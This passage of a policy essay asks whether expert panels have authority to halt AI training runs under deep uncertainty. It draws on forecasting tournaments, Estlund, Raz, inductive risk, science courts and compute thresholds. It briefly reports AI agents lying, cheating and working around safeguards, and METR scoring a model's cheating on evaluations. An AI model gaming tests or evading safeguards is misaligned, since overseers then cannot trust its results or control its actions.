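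The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader noted that the section had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median expert's forecast amounted to about two. With so few problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from roughly 12 to 62 per cent. The forecast was still wrong, and in the same direction as several earlier ones.

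When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of these outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

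Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the extinction forecasts to prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, since people trained in forecasting tend to beat specialists. These results give that advice little support, at least for AI. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but a median removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most of the group underestimates the pace of progress, the median will too.

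The panel needs to know whether a good record on benchmarks makes someone more credible about catastrophe. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. Selecting the most accurate forecasters would therefore not have given a panel a distinctly higher or lower estimate. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and a rough measure makes any real correlation look smaller.

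A forecaster's track record may still indicate skill at part of a catastrophe forecast. The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether AI becomes powerful enough and on what happens if it does, and benchmark forecasts test judgement about the first. In a survey during the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, or at 1 per cent if human-level or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. A forecaster with these estimates whom the benchmark results convinced that such AI was certain to arrive by 2070 should therefore move from 0.225 to 1 per cent. Moving higher would require a different view of what powerful AI would do, and none of the resolved questions bears on that.

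Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones that are clear and important, but these aims can conflict. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters had given a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate examinations. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. Finke found the same difficulty with treaty conditions.

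### Why experts disagree

Experts might disagree because nobody has the evidence, because they started from different assumptions, or because they want different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which features many scientists and technologists. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points where each pair first diverged. About 40 per cent of these points concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, 19 per cent concerned present facts, and only 11 per cent concerned values.

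In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They differed on whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether people could recover from a serious failure. People can observe how gradually AI advances, but they might learn whether humanity could recover from losing control of it only by losing control, which would make that question answerable only in principle.

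Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises, which may have recovered some values and missed others. But the eight-week debate of 2023, whose participants had far more chance to draw out each other's unstated views, suggested the same conclusion.

People who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree about the probability of catastrophe if they started from different assumptions. Suppose one person begins with a probability of 20 per cent and another with 0.12 per cent, and both then learn something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by ten, so the first moves to 71 per cent and the second to 1.2 per cent. Raising the second person's estimate to 20 per cent would take evidence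 about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. In fields with plenty of data, evidence of that strength accumulates and opinions converge, as they have on the number of road deaths. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have had little evidence that both sides regard as strong.

So the experts disagree mostly because they don't know enough, and each relies on a prior outlook instead. Weinberg's later test for trans-science was whether a probability is highly uncertain, and estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred easily meet it. The question could remain trans-scientific even if the experts agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future forecasters to start from the published medians, which could narrow the range without anyone having learned anything about AI.

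Deciding how to act on a probability estimate involves values. Some sceptics in the 2023 debate considered a 1 per cent risk high, and one thought a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. A panel member who held that view could vote to halt training over a 1 per cent risk, while another who put the risk at 10 per cent could vote to continue, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same model.

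## Whether experts keep their authority on questions they cannot settle

When forecasts of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred, a developer can easily object to a panel that orders it to stop. The developer can argue that experts have authority only to the extent that they know the answer, and that nobody can know whether an unfinished model will be dangerous.

The word "authority" has two meanings here. Someone with epistemic authority, such as a seismologist explaining an earthquake, has a claim to be believed because they know more. Practical authority is a claim to be obeyed, whatever the basis for that claim. A police officer directing traffic has it, since drivers must stop at her signal even if they can see the road better than she can.

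The first premise is plausible for epistemic authority but false for practical authority, because a traffic officer's right to direct drivers does not depend on knowing more than they do. The argument may therefore give the developer a reason to doubt the panel's predictions, but not yet a reason to disobey the panel's orders.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) denies that knowing better gives someone the right to command others. A patient has good reason to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so people are tempted to base its authority on expertise instead. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Some people may well know better than others what the law should be, but that does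 not settle who should make it. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of a dietitian, who may know what her relatives should eat without having any right to control their meals.

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. People could then settle whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by deciding whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only Catholics would have to decide. Estlund thinks the principle is no better when applied to economists. It would presumably be no better for AI scientists.

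If Estlund is right, even knowing exactly what a finished model would do would not entitle a panel of scientists to halt its training. The panel would need some other ground, such as a law passed by an elected legislature. If it had that ground, gaps in its members' knowledge would not automatically take it away. The developer's argument relies on a link between knowledge and authority that may not exist.

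The dietitian's relatives mostly risk their own health, whereas a developer may put millions of other people at risk. That is a strong reason for someone to have the power to stop the developer, but not a reason for the experts to have it.

Estlund holds that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one race may rule the others, but he counts many mistaken views as qualified. Claims based on expertise tend to fail this test because reasonable people can doubt the experts. Caplan's research had controlled for educated people's race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replied that citizens could still reasonably worry that educated people tend to have some other trait that distorts their judgement and that nobody had yet thought to check. Citizens could worry similarly about AI experts, many of whom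 have worked for the developers, while others belong to movements that formed out of concern about the danger.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed with him that a majority bosses people just as an expert panel would.

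However, Estlund thinks democracy's authority also depends on how good its decisions are. A coin toss would give everyone an equal chance of affecting the result and would cost much less than an election, yet nobody would accept laws made that way. He infers that people expect votes to produce better decisions than chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not release a convict she privately believes innocent, even if she is right, because the verdict binds her. It would not bind her if trials convicted people at random. The verdict has authority because the procedure tends to get the right answer, and it keeps that authority even when the procedure gets a case wrong.

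This suggests a more defensible first premise, that a panel with a proper mandate may rule on a question only if its procedure does better than chance. To defeat the panel's claim to authority, the developer would then have to show that its rulings were no better than chance, which is much harder than showing that its members lack certainty.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his argument, gives a different reason why experts should not automatically rule. Who decides can affect which options are available, so ordinary people with good options may do better than experts with bad ones, even if the experts choose perfectly. A halting panel could have this problem if developers resented it and withheld their test results. Officials with less expertise might then make better decisions if the developers trusted them.

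### Weinberg on the duty of scientists

Weinberg did not want scientists to settle trans-scientific questions among themselves. He thought their opinions on these questions carried less weight than opinions based on rigorous evidence, and that scientists had "no monopoly on wisdom" there. These questions affect everyone, so he thought everyone had some right to be heard. He cited the saying that the person whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something. In a democracy, he wrote, the public has as much right to take part as it demands.

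Weinberg thought scientists had a special duty to make clear where science ends. He expected them to find this hard, because experts disagree about how far their expertise extends and people defending a position rarely like to admit a limit. In the bitter dispute over low doses of radiation, neither the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin nor the many nuclear scientists who opposed them were quite willing to say that science could not resolve the question. Pachocki came closer to fulfilling this duty when he admitted that he did not know which abilities would appear in OpenAI's next models.

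Weinberg ended his paper with a warning that the British political theorist Harold Laski had published in 1930. Laski wrote that expertise "sacrifices the insight of common sense to intensity of experience". He thought experts had a caste spirit that led them to neglect evidence from outside their own ranks. He also thought they failed to see that their judgements on human problems involved values with no special validity, unless those judgements were purely factual. A panel of computer scientists could make both mistakes by overlooking what power grid operators know about their own defences and treating its own tolerance for risk as a technical finding.

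Weinberg thought public involvement had made American reactors safer. They had containment shells, which are meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, while Soviet pressurised water reactors had none until shortly before he wrote. Soviet engineers did not think an accident that would need a shell was credible, and the Soviet public had no automatic right to take part in the debate. The engineers later changed their minds, though Weinberg could not say how much the American debate had influenced them.

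Weinberg also saw a drawback to public debate. It makes an unlikely accident seem more plausible than the scientists who first described it intended, and he thought safety and emergency systems had come to almost dominate American reactor technology. Public debate about AI could exaggerate remote dangers in the same way.

Weinberg thought scientists should stay involved after saying where science ends. They have knowledge that borders on the trans-scientific questions, and he wanted them to use it to bring order to the debate. The argument against the panel leaves out this knowledge.

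### Who knows more about what

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked how to make decisions that depend on science before scientists agree. Politicians usually cannot wait for a consensus, so they have to decide who counts as an expert before anyone knows who is right. Collins and Evans proposed judging expertise by experience in the relevant work, whether or not the person has formal qualifications.

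Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work well with the people who do it. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may acquire interactional expertise without ever being able to contribute to physics.

Collins and Evans take their main example from a study by the sociologist Brian Wynne. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. The farmers knew how sheep behave on the hills and where rainwater goes, and they had farmed near the Sellafield nuclear site since soon after the Second World War. In some respects their contributory expertise exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans point out that the two groups could have combined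 their knowledge if the scientists had learned to understand the farmers, without the farmers having to learn the scientists' language.

By the same standard, many eminent people lose their special status. Collins and Evans treat scientists outside the relevant specialism as ordinary citizens. Such scientists are often more certain than the specialists because they learn the subject from simplified accounts that leave out the remaining doubts. A famous computer scientist who has never tested a frontier model may therefore be a worse choice for a halting panel than an obscure engineer who tests them every week. Collins and Evans make some allowance for managers of large projects, who can draw on their experience of contributing to a related science.

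Specialists know more than laypeople about some parts of the panel's question but not others, which complicates the developer's second premise, that nobody can know whether the unfinished model will be dangerous. Engineers who fit scaling laws can forecast a model's loss far better than laypeople can, and experienced testers know more than anyone else about what a checkpoint can do. Network defenders and intelligence officers are among those with contributory expertise in the likely harm, while AI researchers may have only interactional expertise. On the chance of human extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the forecasters' reasons that made them more credible than anyone else's. Nobody has contributory expertise in how much risk is acceptable. Collins and Evans assign such matters to the political side of a decision, in which scientists take part as citizens.

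The second premise is therefore false for several parts of the question, unless "know" means "know with certainty". Experts have the largest advantage on questions they can test, and their advantage is smaller for questions closer to catastrophe.

### How large an advantage is enough

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, summarises his answer as two conditions. People must act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority's directives than if they follow their own judgement. Acting well on the matter must also be more important than deciding it for oneself.

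Placani illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well and does not mind who decides about toys does better to follow the rule. The rule then replaces her own reasons for and against the toys, much as a court's final judgement replaces the parties' arguments.

Raz's first condition is comparative, so the panel can meet it without knowing the answer. Developers already have a reason not to cause a disaster, whether or not avoiding one is profitable. Suppose the panel would judge 70 per cent of models correctly and the developer 60 per cent. If all mistakes were equally bad, the developer would do better to defer to the panel.

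In principle, then, any advantage, however small, satisfies the first condition. The second condition makes a small advantage less decisive, because a developer, like anyone else, has some interest in making its own decisions. Placani doubts that people can always weigh this interest against the benefit of better decisions, since the two values may have no common measure. She adds that people may be unable to tell whether they are acting better if it is vague what acting well involves. A halting rule that refers only to "danger" would cause this difficulty.

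A panel might satisfy the first condition even if its members knew no more than the developers. Members of the yacht club benefit from having one board run the marina, even if its directors are no wiser than they are. Similarly, a developer might want to pause but fear that its rivals would carry on. An order binding every developer could help it do what it already thought best.

Even so, Raz accepts that his two conditions are not always sufficient. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which a client would do better to follow a financial expert's directions than her own judgement, yet the expert has no right to command her. The counterexample is close to Estlund's objection, and it means a panel with better judgement than the developers would still need a mandate.

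### Who could check the experts

Placani's main concern is a further requirement in Raz's account, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, interprets this to mean that people must be able to assess the authority's track record, but need not be able to follow its reasoning.

A panel's small advantage over the developer would be very hard to see in a track record. Suppose each judged a separate set of models whose dangers later became clear. Detecting a difference between 70 and 60 per cent accuracy would take about 350 judgements on each side, by the formula for the size of an uplift trial, while detecting a difference between 90 and 60 per cent would take only about 30. Developers train too few frontier models for anyone to confirm the smaller difference, so a panel's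 advantage may have to be large for anyone to have good reason to believe in it.

A halt also removes some of the evidence about whether it was justified. If a panel stops a training run, nobody finds out what the finished model would have done, and a needless halt may never come to light. A panel that halted every run would have no missed dangers on its record. Organisers could partly solve this problem by giving panellists results from the early checkpoints of older models, with the names removed, and asking them to predict how the finished models performed. This would test how well they forecast capability, but not how well they forecast harm.

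Turner (2001), in *What is the Problem with Experts?*, identifies two difficulties that experts create for liberal democracy. Inequality of knowledge might turn rule by citizens into a sham. The state might also lose its neutrality in public debate if it pays for experts' opinions and gives them a special status. A common reply is that the public has the final say, because people can reject a claim to expertise and often do. Turner concludes that expertise and liberal democracy can coexist in principle.

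He also sorts experts by how they win acceptance, in a scheme that Collins and Evans summarise. Nearly everyone believes physics works and so accepts physicists as experts. Theologians have authority only among believers, and some therapists create their own followers. Other experts get their audience from professional agencies that promote them or from government departments that use their advice.

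A halting panel could easily mix these types. A tester who makes a model break into a network in front of sceptics earns acceptance in much the same way as a physicist. Someone who estimates the probability of extinction mostly convinces people who already share her outlook. If a government appointed both, they would have the same official standing, and the public might not notice that they had gained acceptance in different ways.

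Philosophers disagree about whether expert authority needs public recognition. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, rejects the view that people have expert authority only if the public judges them reliable, and considers the public poorly equipped to settle disagreements between experts. *Critical Elitism* argues that expert authority ultimately depends on the judgement of a public that can protest and scrutinise. Each view seems right about one kind of authority. A tester can know what a model can do even if nobody believes her. But if her finding leads to an order that restricts other people, they have a fair claim to some way of checking it.

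People can do some checking of experts without understanding the science, an ability Collins and Evans call discrimination. An outsider can ask whether an expert has relevant experience, whether her earlier claims proved unreliable, whether she contradicts herself, and whether her conclusion suits her interests suspiciously well. The Cumbrian farmers distrusted statements from Sellafield because they had dealt with its managers for years. These checks would apply both to a developer that calls its own model safe and to a panel that needs dangerous models to justify its budget.

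### One test result, two rulings

Even a panel with a proven record could not rule simply by reporting what it knew. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk."

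Suppose a halt trigger is a success rate of at least 20 per cent at breaking into the copy of the power company's network. In 20 attempts, the checkpoint succeeds twice. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed at most twice in about 21 per cent of such tests, so the result doesn't rule out that the checkpoint has reached the trigger.

A panel that considers a missed danger the worse error might declare the trigger reached unless the tests excluded a 20 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, which would require failure in all 20 attempts. A panel that considers a needless halt the worse error might demand 95 per cent confidence that the rate was above 20 per cent, which would require at least eight successes. On any result from one success to seven, the first panel would rule that the trigger had been reached and the second that it had not, though they might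 agree on every fact about the test.

They could state their choice as a ratio. Let *H* be the cost of a needless halt, *M* the cost of missing a dangerous model, and *p* the probability that the model has reached the trigger. Halting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

If halting a safe model is as bad as missing a dangerous one, the panel should halt when *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 50 per cent. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad, it should halt when *p* is above 1 per cent.

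The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a hypothesis's probability and let someone else choose the threshold. This would take the most obvious value judgement away from the panel. But Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct.

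The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the problem can also arise earlier, when scientists decide how to classify their data. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist anxious not to miss a cause of cancer has a reason to count a doubtful slide as cancerous, while one who fears needless regulation has a reason not to. METR faced a similar choice over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and that choice could change its estimate of the model's time horizon more than twentyfold. A minister who received only a final probability would not know that anyone had made such a choice.

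So Laski was right that experts can bring their own values into what looks like a finding. But the evidence limits how much those values can affect the finding. No panel that weighed errors reasonably would treat 20 successes in 20 attempts as a sign that the model could not do the task.

### Reasons the public can accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs more than a forecaster's word before it restricts people. They say officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Their argument rests on the liberal principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for an explanation grows, in their view, when a policy imposes heavy burdens and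 some people bear more of them than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would make companies and users give up real benefits because of a speculative risk. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

A halt to training would also burden some people more than others, so their demand is reasonable. However, it may be too strict about what the public has to accept. Reasonable people often reject a jury's verdict, but on Estlund's account it still binds them if the trial followed a procedure they have no reasonable ground to reject. Likewise, a panel might be able to enforce a controversial ruling if people accepted how the panel reached it. The panel would still owe the public an explanation, which could describe the tests, its members' disagreements and the errors it was trying to avoid, without proving that the model was dangerous.

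A 2026 essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, subtitled *Will we agree about AI risks in time?*, expresses respect for the standards of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to keep, although its author fears extinction from AI and strongly disagrees with them about the danger. Courts exclude rumours and impressions of a defendant's character, even though these may be genuine evidence. Scientists similarly set aside arguments that might persuade a perfectly rational person, so that people with different starting assumptions can agree on what remains. The author expects looser standards to be more likely to produce bans on vaccines than careful regulation of AI.

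These standards cause delay. Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish scientist, estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. According to the essay, a scientific consensus took about another eighty years, and the first report of the United Nations' climate panel came 94 years after his estimate. The author thinks similar delays with AI have "a serious chance of getting us killed".

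Evidence about AI capability can go out of date quickly. A randomised trial at METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR's researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on because they did not want to risk doing their normal work without AI. The experiment no longer worked, and the developers' reluctance to give up the tools was a sign of how much the tools had improved.

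The author still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards. Many AI agents now exist, and researchers have seen thousands of public examples of them lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Rapid progress gives scientists more to study, so they might agree faster than they did on climate change or tobacco. Agreement is more plausible on how models behave than on the probability of extinction, where eight weeks of argument between sceptics and concerned experts changed very little.

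The comparison with courts also suggests a way to keep the standards with less delay, since courts require different levels of proof for different decisions. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a judge can order someone to stop building on disputed land for a few weeks on much weaker evidence, because waiting for a full trial could make the verdict useless. Rudner's argument explains why both standards can be reasonable. The essay and Narayanan and Kapoor both treat the standard of evidence as something society should protect, but neither has shown that a short pause needs as much evidence as a permanent ban.

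### If nobody can certify safety either

The developer's argument also depends on an unstated assumption, that training may continue unless someone with authority rules that the model will be dangerous. With the opposite assumption, the same reasoning leads to a halt:

1. Training may continue only if someone with authority certifies that the model will be safe.
2. Experts have authority to certify this only as far as they know it.
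3. Nobody can know that a model still in training will be safe.
4. Therefore training may not continue.

The limits of science do not determine which starting assumption is right. In a free society, people may usually act without first proving that their actions are harmless, and Narayanan and Kapoor's principle belongs to that tradition. But governments have reversed the burden of proof for some technologies, including nuclear power, the one Weinberg knew best. An American company needed a licence to build a reactor, and the licensing board had to find "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe. The board could not have licensed any reactor if the law had required certainty.

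A developer might say that it is not certifying anything, only exercising its freedom to train. That is a serious political argument, but it no longer relies on the experts' ignorance. If the developer adds that its own scientists expect the model to be safe, their forecast depends on the same curves and guesses about future techniques as the panel's. One forecast may have better evidence than the other, but lack of certainty counts equally against both.

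Once testers have a checkpoint, the panel and the developer are no longer in the same position, because tests can prove that a dangerous capability is present but not that it is absent. If the developer insists that nobody should act without certain knowledge, the panel can occasionally meet that standard, but the developer's own assurances of safety never can.

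## Ways to decide on a halt when science cannot settle the question

Even if nobody can say whether an unfinished model will be dangerous, someone has to decide whether its training continues. A simple rule compares the cost of a halt with the harm it might prevent. Let *C* be the cost of the halt, *H* the size of the harm, and *p* the probability of that harm if training continues. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, so a halt is worth its cost when

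*p* > *C* / *H*.

*H* here stands for the harm, whereas in the last section it stood for the cost of a needless halt. The threshold in the last section was slightly lower because that calculation included the cost of halting only when the model was safe. The two thresholds are almost equal when the harm is much larger than the cost.

The rule assumes that a halt prevents the harm entirely. If a rival might train a similar model anyway, a halt only lowers the probability of harm from *p* to *q*, and it is worth its cost when (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

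### Five experts and one threshold

All the numbers in this example are invented. A six-month halt would cost $10 billion and prevent a possible harm of $2 trillion, so the threshold *C*/*H* is 0.5 per cent. Five experts estimate the probability of the harm.

| Expert | Estimate | Expected harm | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | $1 billion | Continue |
| 2 | 0.1% | $2 billion | Continue |
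| 3 | 0.3% | $6 billion | Continue |
| 4 | 2% | $40 billion | Halt |
| 5 | 10% | $200 billion | Halt |

The median estimate is 0.3 per cent, which favours continuing, but the mean is 2.5 per cent, which favours a halt. The mean is the better guide if the panel trusts all five experts equally. It is hard to tell whether it should, since none of them has a record of predicting catastrophes.

New evidence would have to be strong to make the experts agree. By Bayes' rule, to raise the lowest estimate to the threshold, the evidence would have to be ten times as likely if the harm is coming as if it is not. To lower the highest estimate to the threshold, it would have to be 22 times as likely if the harm is not coming as if it is.

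The experts' disagreement affects the decision only because the threshold lies between their estimates. If the halt cost $400 billion, the threshold would be 20 per cent and all five experts would continue. If it cost $400 million, roughly the price of one week at the same rate, the threshold would be 0.02 per cent and all five would halt, as long as a week was enough to prevent the harm. A week might be enough to finish a test.

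Scientists cannot supply *H* on their own, because it requires putting a price on lives. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, remarks that officials rarely want to take responsibility openly for such prices and prefer to say that science or procedure forced their decision.

### How low the bar should be

The threshold falls as the possible harm grows. If the harm in the example were $200 trillion, a probability of one in 20,000 would justify the same halt, and all five experts' estimates are above that. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) treats it as a basic rule of safety that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. He accuses the editors of *Nature* of forgetting this rule when they dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

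Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather and argued for a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

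Price suggests basing a standard for AI on commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species.

Taking a risk seriously usually costs much less than halting a training run, so it is justified at a lower probability of harm. If the possible harm is $2 trillion, a $1 million investigation that would prevent it is worthwhile at a probability of one in two million, while a $10 billion halt needs a probability of one in 200. Someone could therefore accept Price's principle, pay for the investigation and still vote to continue training. His aviation standard requires more than this, and it doesn't account for the cost of meeting it.

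Critics say such reasoning might prohibit almost anything if someone claims it could cause a large enough disaster. Price finds this worry reasonable but thinks it has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

### Hearings and the science court

For trans-scientific questions, Weinberg favoured a formal hearing, in which people with opposing views cross-examine each other before a board that then decides. He had in mind the licensing of American reactors, in which Atomic Energy Commission staff first examined each application in detail and opponents could then challenge it before a licensing board.

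Weinberg thought hearings were the wrong way to settle scientific questions, because lawyers can test a witness's honesty but are poor judges of her competence. But on trans-scientific questions, honesty matters at least as much as competence, and cross-examination can make a witness admit where her knowledge stops. The experts give evidence and opinions, and the board decides.

Such a hearing may be unequal. Harold Green, a professor whom Weinberg cites, objected that members of the public usually knew less than the applicant and that the commission's staff took the applicant's side. Weinberg replied that many applicants found the staff's reviews painfully slow. The inequality could be worse with AI, since a developer's opponents could not test a checkpoint unless the developer gave them access.

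The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to use a similar procedure for the facts alone. In *Science Court*, Jurs (2010) traces the idea from Kantrowitz's first proposal in 1967 to a White House task force in 1976. Advocates for each side would question one another before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, since specialists in the disputed field might already have taken sides. The panel would publish a report listing the statements both sides accepted, its findings on disputed statements, and the points on which the evidence allowed no finding. In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) explained that the court would not recommend public action.

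In a dispute over a checkpoint, both sides might accept that the checkpoint broke into the test network in every attempt. The judges might find that its failures on another task came from a faulty test harness. They would probably have to report that they could make no finding on what the finished model would be able to do. Their report would help a halting panel, but it would leave the panel's hardest question unanswered.

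Critics doubted that the court could separate facts from values. Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter already involves political judgement. Richard Talbott thought that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute would probably have firm views on it. The task force itself, as quoted by Field, had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", though it did expect the court to provide credible technical grounds for urgent decisions.

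The science court never had a full-scale test. It lost political support after the 1976 presidential election, and a plan to use it in a dispute over a Minnesota power line was never carried out. Academics ran smaller experiments, and in many of them the two sides settled some of their disagreements while preparing their cases. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had served on the task force, concluded that judges might add little, because the remaining disputes might be impossible to resolve with the available evidence.

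Hearings can also take too long. American regulators once held a formal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts. According to Field, it lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript. A training run takes months, so a developer allowed to keep training during the hearing benefits from every delay. Pausing training until the board rules gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but it also encourages opponents to stall.

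### Changing the technology

Engineers can sometimes make an unanswerable question less important. Weinberg observed that during the dispute over the 170-millirem radiation limit, engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the limit or less, and regulators were lowering the limit accordingly. Scientists still could not say how much harm a small dose did, but the dose was now much closer to zero, which they all agreed was harmless.

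In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg made a similar case for reactors whose design prevents meltdowns without relying on emergency systems. If such a reactor works, the public can largely ignore the uncertain estimates of how often other designs would melt down. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz had proposed the same approach for chemical plants in 1974, soon after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people.

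A halting panel would therefore ask experts whether a safeguard works rather than whether a catastrophe will happen. In the invented example, a safeguard that made the harm a hundred times less likely would reduce the highest estimate from 10 to 0.1 per cent. All five experts would then support continuing, although they would disagree about the risk as much as before.

The hundredfold reduction is hard to prove. Inspectors could measure a reactor's emissions even though nobody could measure the health effects. Testers can measure how often a safeguard stops today's models, but a more capable model may get past it. Weinberg also warned that a perfect technical fix is usually unavailable at an affordable price.

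### Risks too small to regulate

Regulators can also set a level below which they ignore a risk. Lawyers call such a risk *de minimis*, meaning too small to concern the law. Weinberg and his colleague Howard Adler applied the principle to radiation in 1978. They argued that people have always lived with natural radiation, so it cannot have been very harmful, and a comparatively small additional dose should be acceptable. Adler suggested about 20 millirems a year, which is roughly how much the natural dose varies. Scientists can measure the natural dose and its variation, but regulators have to choose how small an additional dose must be for them to ignore it.

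In his conclusion, printed in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986), Weinberg suggested a similar cutoff: ignoring accidents with a probability of about one in 10 million to one in 100 million per year. This is roughly how often the asteroids or comets thought to have caused mass extinctions may have hit the earth. He called the suggestion "not entirely fanciful" and offered his remedies hesitantly.

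AI would probably not qualify for this exemption. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. That averages about one in 20,000 per year, roughly 500 times Weinberg's higher cutoff. A developer who thought the true figure was below the cutoff could not show it by testing, since the 3/*n* rule would require about 30 million trouble-free trials.

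The comparison with natural radiation might help with smaller models. A panel could treat models already in public use as the background and exempt any new model that adds little to what they can do. But people have lived with natural radiation throughout their history and with capable AI models for only a few years, so this background is much less reassuring. Chris Whipple, whose paper the National Academies' *Uncertainty* summarises, feared that a *de minimis* rule would reinforce regulators' habit of relying on very cautious assumptions, which he thought protected neither health nor the environment well.

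### Measurable stand-ins

A panel can avoid arguing about danger in each case if the halt trigger is something easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. Experts are then needed mainly when the limit is set, and an inspector can apply it without expertise in catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. An American executive order, since rescinded, imposed duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Both thresholds were set to identify models that need extra attention, not to halt them.

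Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found that experts preferred this limited role. In September and October 2024, they asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society to rate statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable scored 1.20. The statement that it should be used to select models for closer examination scored 0.68, though respondents from the private sector tended to disagree.

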